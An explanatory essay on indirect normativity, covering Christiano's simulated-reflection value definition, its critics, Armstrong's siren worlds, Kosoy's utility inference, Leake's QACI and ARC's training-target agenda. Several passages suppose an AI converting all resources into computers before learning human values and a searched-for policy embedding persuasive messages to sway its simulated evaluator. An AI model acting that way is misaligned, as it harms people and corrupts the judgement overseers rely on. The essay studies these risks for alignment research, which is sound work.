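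The example needs a scrambling function that gives every record a different output. An ordinary 256-bit hash won't work, because on average 2^(10¹² − 256) different trillion-bit records share each hash. Cryptographers have one-to-one functions that seem infeasible to reverse, so the counterexample still works if it uses one of them.

Christiano replied that the machine could notice that people predict one another well, and either borrow their methods or ask them. The critic doubted this too, because the machine would have to know that U concerns a human before it could borrow the methods, and it isn't clear what it would ask about torture when nobody can define the word formally. The critic also found it implausible that, even with the plain measurements, the machine could form a usable picture of the person at the start, when its computing power might be within a factor of about a hundred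 of what is needed to emulate a brain.

The counterexample refutes the claim that a machine can infer from a definition whatever the people who wrote it can. It doesn't affect an ideal search, which returns the same policy for the hashed and plain versions. But for a limited machine, one definition of a number can be useful and another definition of the same number useless, so the designer should supply the record in its most readable form, along with evidence of how it came about. This gives the typed log an advantage over brain measurements. The log holds less information about the person, but much of that information is in sentences, some of which may be about torture.

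In a later exchange with Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy argued that there are general limits on the goals a machine can pursue. One can train a predictor on the conclusions of randomly generated short proofs, but it will do well only on mathematical statements that have short proofs, and claims about the result of a century of reflection probably don't. Christiano accepted that such a predictor wouldn't be optimal. He thought that a person could still sincerely try to maximise the outcome of a reflective process too complex to simulate, and that a machine needs near-optimal skill only at subsidiary tasks with quick feedback, such as gathering resources. Even so, he described the approach as at best a plan B, in case nothing with more direct feedback works.

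### What the machine does before it understands U

A machine that begins with only a vague idea of U may do damage while it learns more. If the surest way to learn U is to run the definition, the machine has a reason to turn everything within reach into computers. Participants in the 2012 discussion worried that the machine might use up the universe before learning that people mattered. Until then, it would have no moral guidance, unlike a machine whose designers had explained something of human values at the start.

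The usual answer is that the machine needs very little understanding to avoid the worst mistakes. Suppose that using all available resources, including cities, would make U equal to 1 if the reflecting person does not care about people now alive, and 0 otherwise. Leaving those people unharmed would make U equal to 0.999 either way, because cities are a tiny share of the resources. The machine should then spare them if it assigns a probability of more than one in a thousand to U depending on their survival.

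That threshold is low enough to be reassuring about a machine that knows U comes from a human being. A machine with only the hashed record might not reach it, because it has no particular reason to think that U favours people over any other arrangement of matter. The calculation also assumes that the machine gives up little by sparing people. Early on, when it has few resources and most of them belong to somebody, it could have to give up much more.

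### A century alone with a terminal

Christiano introduced the idea informally by asking what someone would conclude after 100 years of thought. One reader imagined that a person shut in a box to answer a moral question might be resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. An accurate model of that person would output the same wrong answer.

Christiano answered that the person in T has unlimited computing power and would probably begin by creating a pleasant place to work. The person could also create company by copying H or finding people in simulations of worlds like Earth. But this gives the person great power before they have reflected much. Critics pointed out that early choices about the surroundings would influence all later ones, that someone with unlimited control over their experiences might never return to the question, and that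 one person may not be able to organise a society of copies and keep everyone's values from drifting. A person with a conscience might also refuse to simulate whole worlds to find company, since many of those worlds would contain terrible suffering.

A person who discovered an infinitely fast computer would realize that their situation is hypothetical. Christiano admitted that this could change someone's views about how much hypothetical people matter. One critic objected that if the person's values are partly selfish, the simulated people might direct the machine to serve themselves instead of the living. The critic added that other indirect definitions of value have similar trouble with selfishness.

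These difficulties would arise even if H were a perfect copy, but H is only a model fitted to a finite record. The designer has to decide what the record and the environment should include. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that hunger makes people less charitable and less able to think, which is a reason to leave it out, but that the capacity to suffer from it may be part of what makes people care about others. Choices about the model are therefore also ethical choices, and centuries of simulated thought could magnify their effects.

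Some critics see the complexity of minds as a further obstacle, because a slightly damaged simulation of a brain would talk nonsense, but Christiano argued that if small faults have such obvious effects, a modest record is enough to eliminate the faulty programs. This works only for faults that show up under recorded conditions. A program could still talk normally about lunch and the weather but mispredict what the person would do with an infinite computer. That situation is an untried input, like the fully opened vents, and no real record can contain it.

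Solomonoff's bound gives less protection here than in the greenhouse. It applies to a predictor that sees the true outcome after every prediction, so each mistake reduces the weight of the programs responsible. Inside T there are no true outcomes, only H's own earlier answers. Drawing those answers one at a time from the mixture is equivalent to choosing one program at the start, with probability proportional to its weight, and using it for the entire reflection. If a faulty program has 5% of the weight, its verdict makes up 5% of the final score, however long the reflection lasts. If programs for other worlds have most of the weight, as the malign-prior argument suggests they might, their verdicts make up most of the score.

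Small errors within one program can also accumulate. Suppose H differs significantly from what the real person would say once in 10,000 exchanges. At 200 exchanges a day, a century of reflection would contain about 730 such errors, each affecting everything after it. The designer could divide the work into one-day sessions that each start from H's original state and pass on only written notes. About 2% of sessions would then contain an error. If three copies worked separately and adopted the majority's notes, the rate would fall to about 0.12%, provided their errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because all three copies come from the same record and would share any errors caused by what it omits.

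### Worlds designed to please

Long reflection is supposed to improve the person's judgement, but the search also selects for outcomes that appeal to that judgement, whether or not they are good. In 2014 Armstrong described *siren worlds*, futures built to look as attractive as possible to anyone who inspects them while hiding something terrible. He also described *marketing worlds*, which nobody built to deceive but which a search selects for their appeal.

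Suppose an examiner scores futures out of 100 by how attractive they look. Futures that are as good as they look score at most 95, and one future in a billion is a siren world, which scores 99 but is dreadful to live in. If the examiner draws 1,000 futures at random and picks the most attractive, the chance that the sample includes a siren world is about one in a million, whereas an exhaustive search for the most attractive future always returns one. The examiner's judgement is the same in both cases and is reliable for nearly all futures, so its accuracy on ordinary examples does not predict the result of the exhaustive search.

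The construction contains two searches that could fail in this way. The outer search looks for the policy with the highest V. If H reads each policy before scoring it, a policy can include messages addressed to H, and the policy with the most persuasive messages may win. One participant in the 2012 discussion proposed treating this as the problem of confining an AI, in reverse. Under this proposal, the simulated person should receive nothing from the outer machine and should write out V without seeing any candidates, at least until the people in T understand enough to let the machine in safely.

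A V that H writes in advance can still contain mistakes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* applies *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Even if V is close to the right function, the policy that maximises V may be very different from the one that maximises the right function. The essay discusses the possibility that the right values stand out so clearly that almost anyone who reflected for long enough would find them, but treats this as too uncertain to risk the future on.

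The person in T can also run searches, and unlimited computing makes brute force tempting. A search for the most convincing essay on ethics, out of all essays of up to 10,000 words, would select for persuasiveness, whether or not the essay is right. H might believe the essay and write V accordingly. Searches for proofs are much safer, because persuasive writing can't make a proof checker accept an invalid proof.

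Armstrong's remedy was to search less, for instance by accepting a good enough future from a limited sample. For the search inside T, the designer can put warnings about siren worlds in the opening display, along with a library and a list of other known dangers. The outer search is harder to restrain, since its power was the reason for stating the task formally. A critic of indirect normativity argued that because we can already name these ways of failing, the result of the process can't be the *definition* of human values. This is correct as a point about meaning, but a designer who wants a usable goal can accept it and still hope that a careful, well-warned H comes close enough. Goodhart's law makes it hard to know how close is close enough.

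### Other routes from a person to a goal

Kosoy proposed inferring the utility function directly, without a terminal or a century of reflection. Given a program that describes a person, the machine looks for the utility function that makes it most reasonable to call the program an intelligent agent. The machine could learn to do this from examples. A training procedure would pick a utility function at random, create an agent that pursues it imperfectly in a simulated world, show the machine how the agent behaves, and score the machine's proposed action with the original function. This would supply the feedback that Christiano's U lacks.

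Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because the training examples contain assumptions about how agents fall short of their goals, which simplicity alone couldn't provide. But the inferred values are then only as good as those assumptions. Christiano mainly doubted that the simulated agents in the examples could be made indistinguishable from humans to the machine. This is hard because a machine can recognise abilities that it can't reproduce. For instance, it can check that people solve Sudoku puzzles without being able to solve them in a human way. Christiano expected powerful AI to arrive before anybody could simulate agents that resembled humans closely enough. Kosoy replied that the agents need to be only as complex as the machine's own model of a human.

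Tamsin Leake's proposal, *question-answer counterfactual intervals* or QACI, keeps the person's answers but never separates the person from the world. It works roughly as follows:

1. A computer generates a large file of random bits, which serves as the question. Over a fixed interval, such as a day, a person writes a second file, the answer.
2. The definition considers programs for entire worlds, weighted by simplicity, and looks for short rules that locate the question and the answer in each.
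3. It replaces the random file with a different question, runs the world forward, and reads whatever the person has put in the answer's place.
4. Averaging over the worlds and the rules gives a probability for each possible answer to the new question.

The question is a million random bits so that it is easy to identify. A given stretch of a simulated world matches those bits by accident with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a short rule that finds the file has almost certainly found the real one or a copy. Copies are a problem because changing a backup doesn't affect what the person reads. An answer can also pose further questions, so a long reflection can consist of many one-day intervals.

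The person in QACI has a body, ordinary surroundings and colleagues, and starts each interval fresh, which avoids most of the isolation and drift in T. QACI otherwise shares T's weaknesses. Anyone who opens a file that should contain random bits and finds a sensible question will realise that the situation is counterfactual. Every replacement question is an untried input. The other-world problem also applies directly, because QACI's hypotheses are explicitly programs for whole worlds with rules for extracting data.

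Christiano later tried to remove the hypothetical people as well. In his newer formulation, the present user delegates to a slightly later self, who lives in the real world under the AI's protection. That self delegates to a later one, and so on, until someone in the chain is wise enough to judge. The AI needs to predict only how ordinary people would answer questions about their own future. A critic noted that the chain may lead to very improbable futures, which the AI would not otherwise need to predict well. Christiano also saw that people far along the chain may recognise that something went wrong earlier but refuse to report it, because a different past would mean they never existed.

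### A target for training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has a newer use for a definition like U. ARC hopes to estimate how a trained AI model will behave by analysing the model's structure, and then to train the model until the estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small. In a post about this programme, a researcher speaking only for himself writes that it needs, among other things, a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs or states of the world. He accepts that this function may be slow and impractical.

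A slow function could still be useful if a machine can estimate its value without running it in full. ARC's post illustrates such estimates with a function that equals +1 for integers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to find its average over all integers up to 2³⁰. Suppose someone checks 1,000 integers and gets +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480. Ordinary sampling would give an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. Another method starts from the assumption that the +1s and −1s balance and that each integer is unrelated to the others, so the results change the estimate only for the integers checked. This gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, which is much closer to the truth.

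The second method assumes that the cases are unrelated. ARC's working hypothesis is that when such an assumption fails, there is a structural reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice. If someone has deliberately scrambled the program, it may be impossible to find the reason by inspection, so ARC plans to watch a model during training and note each structure as it forms. The hashed record presents a similar difficulty, and the missing information is again in how someone produced the string.

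ARC's methods are still a long way from handling anything like U. One of their main successes is estimating the average output of certain simple neural networks more efficiently than sampling does, with accuracy averaged over random parameter settings. The post calls the choice of target the most neglected part of the agenda. Its author thinks the most plausible target is a local form of indirect normativity, in which the AI keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and defers to the user's future self on hard questions. Such a target would have to reward the AI for making the world better by the user's eventual judgement, but not for influencing that judgement. He regards separating the two as an unsolved technical problem.
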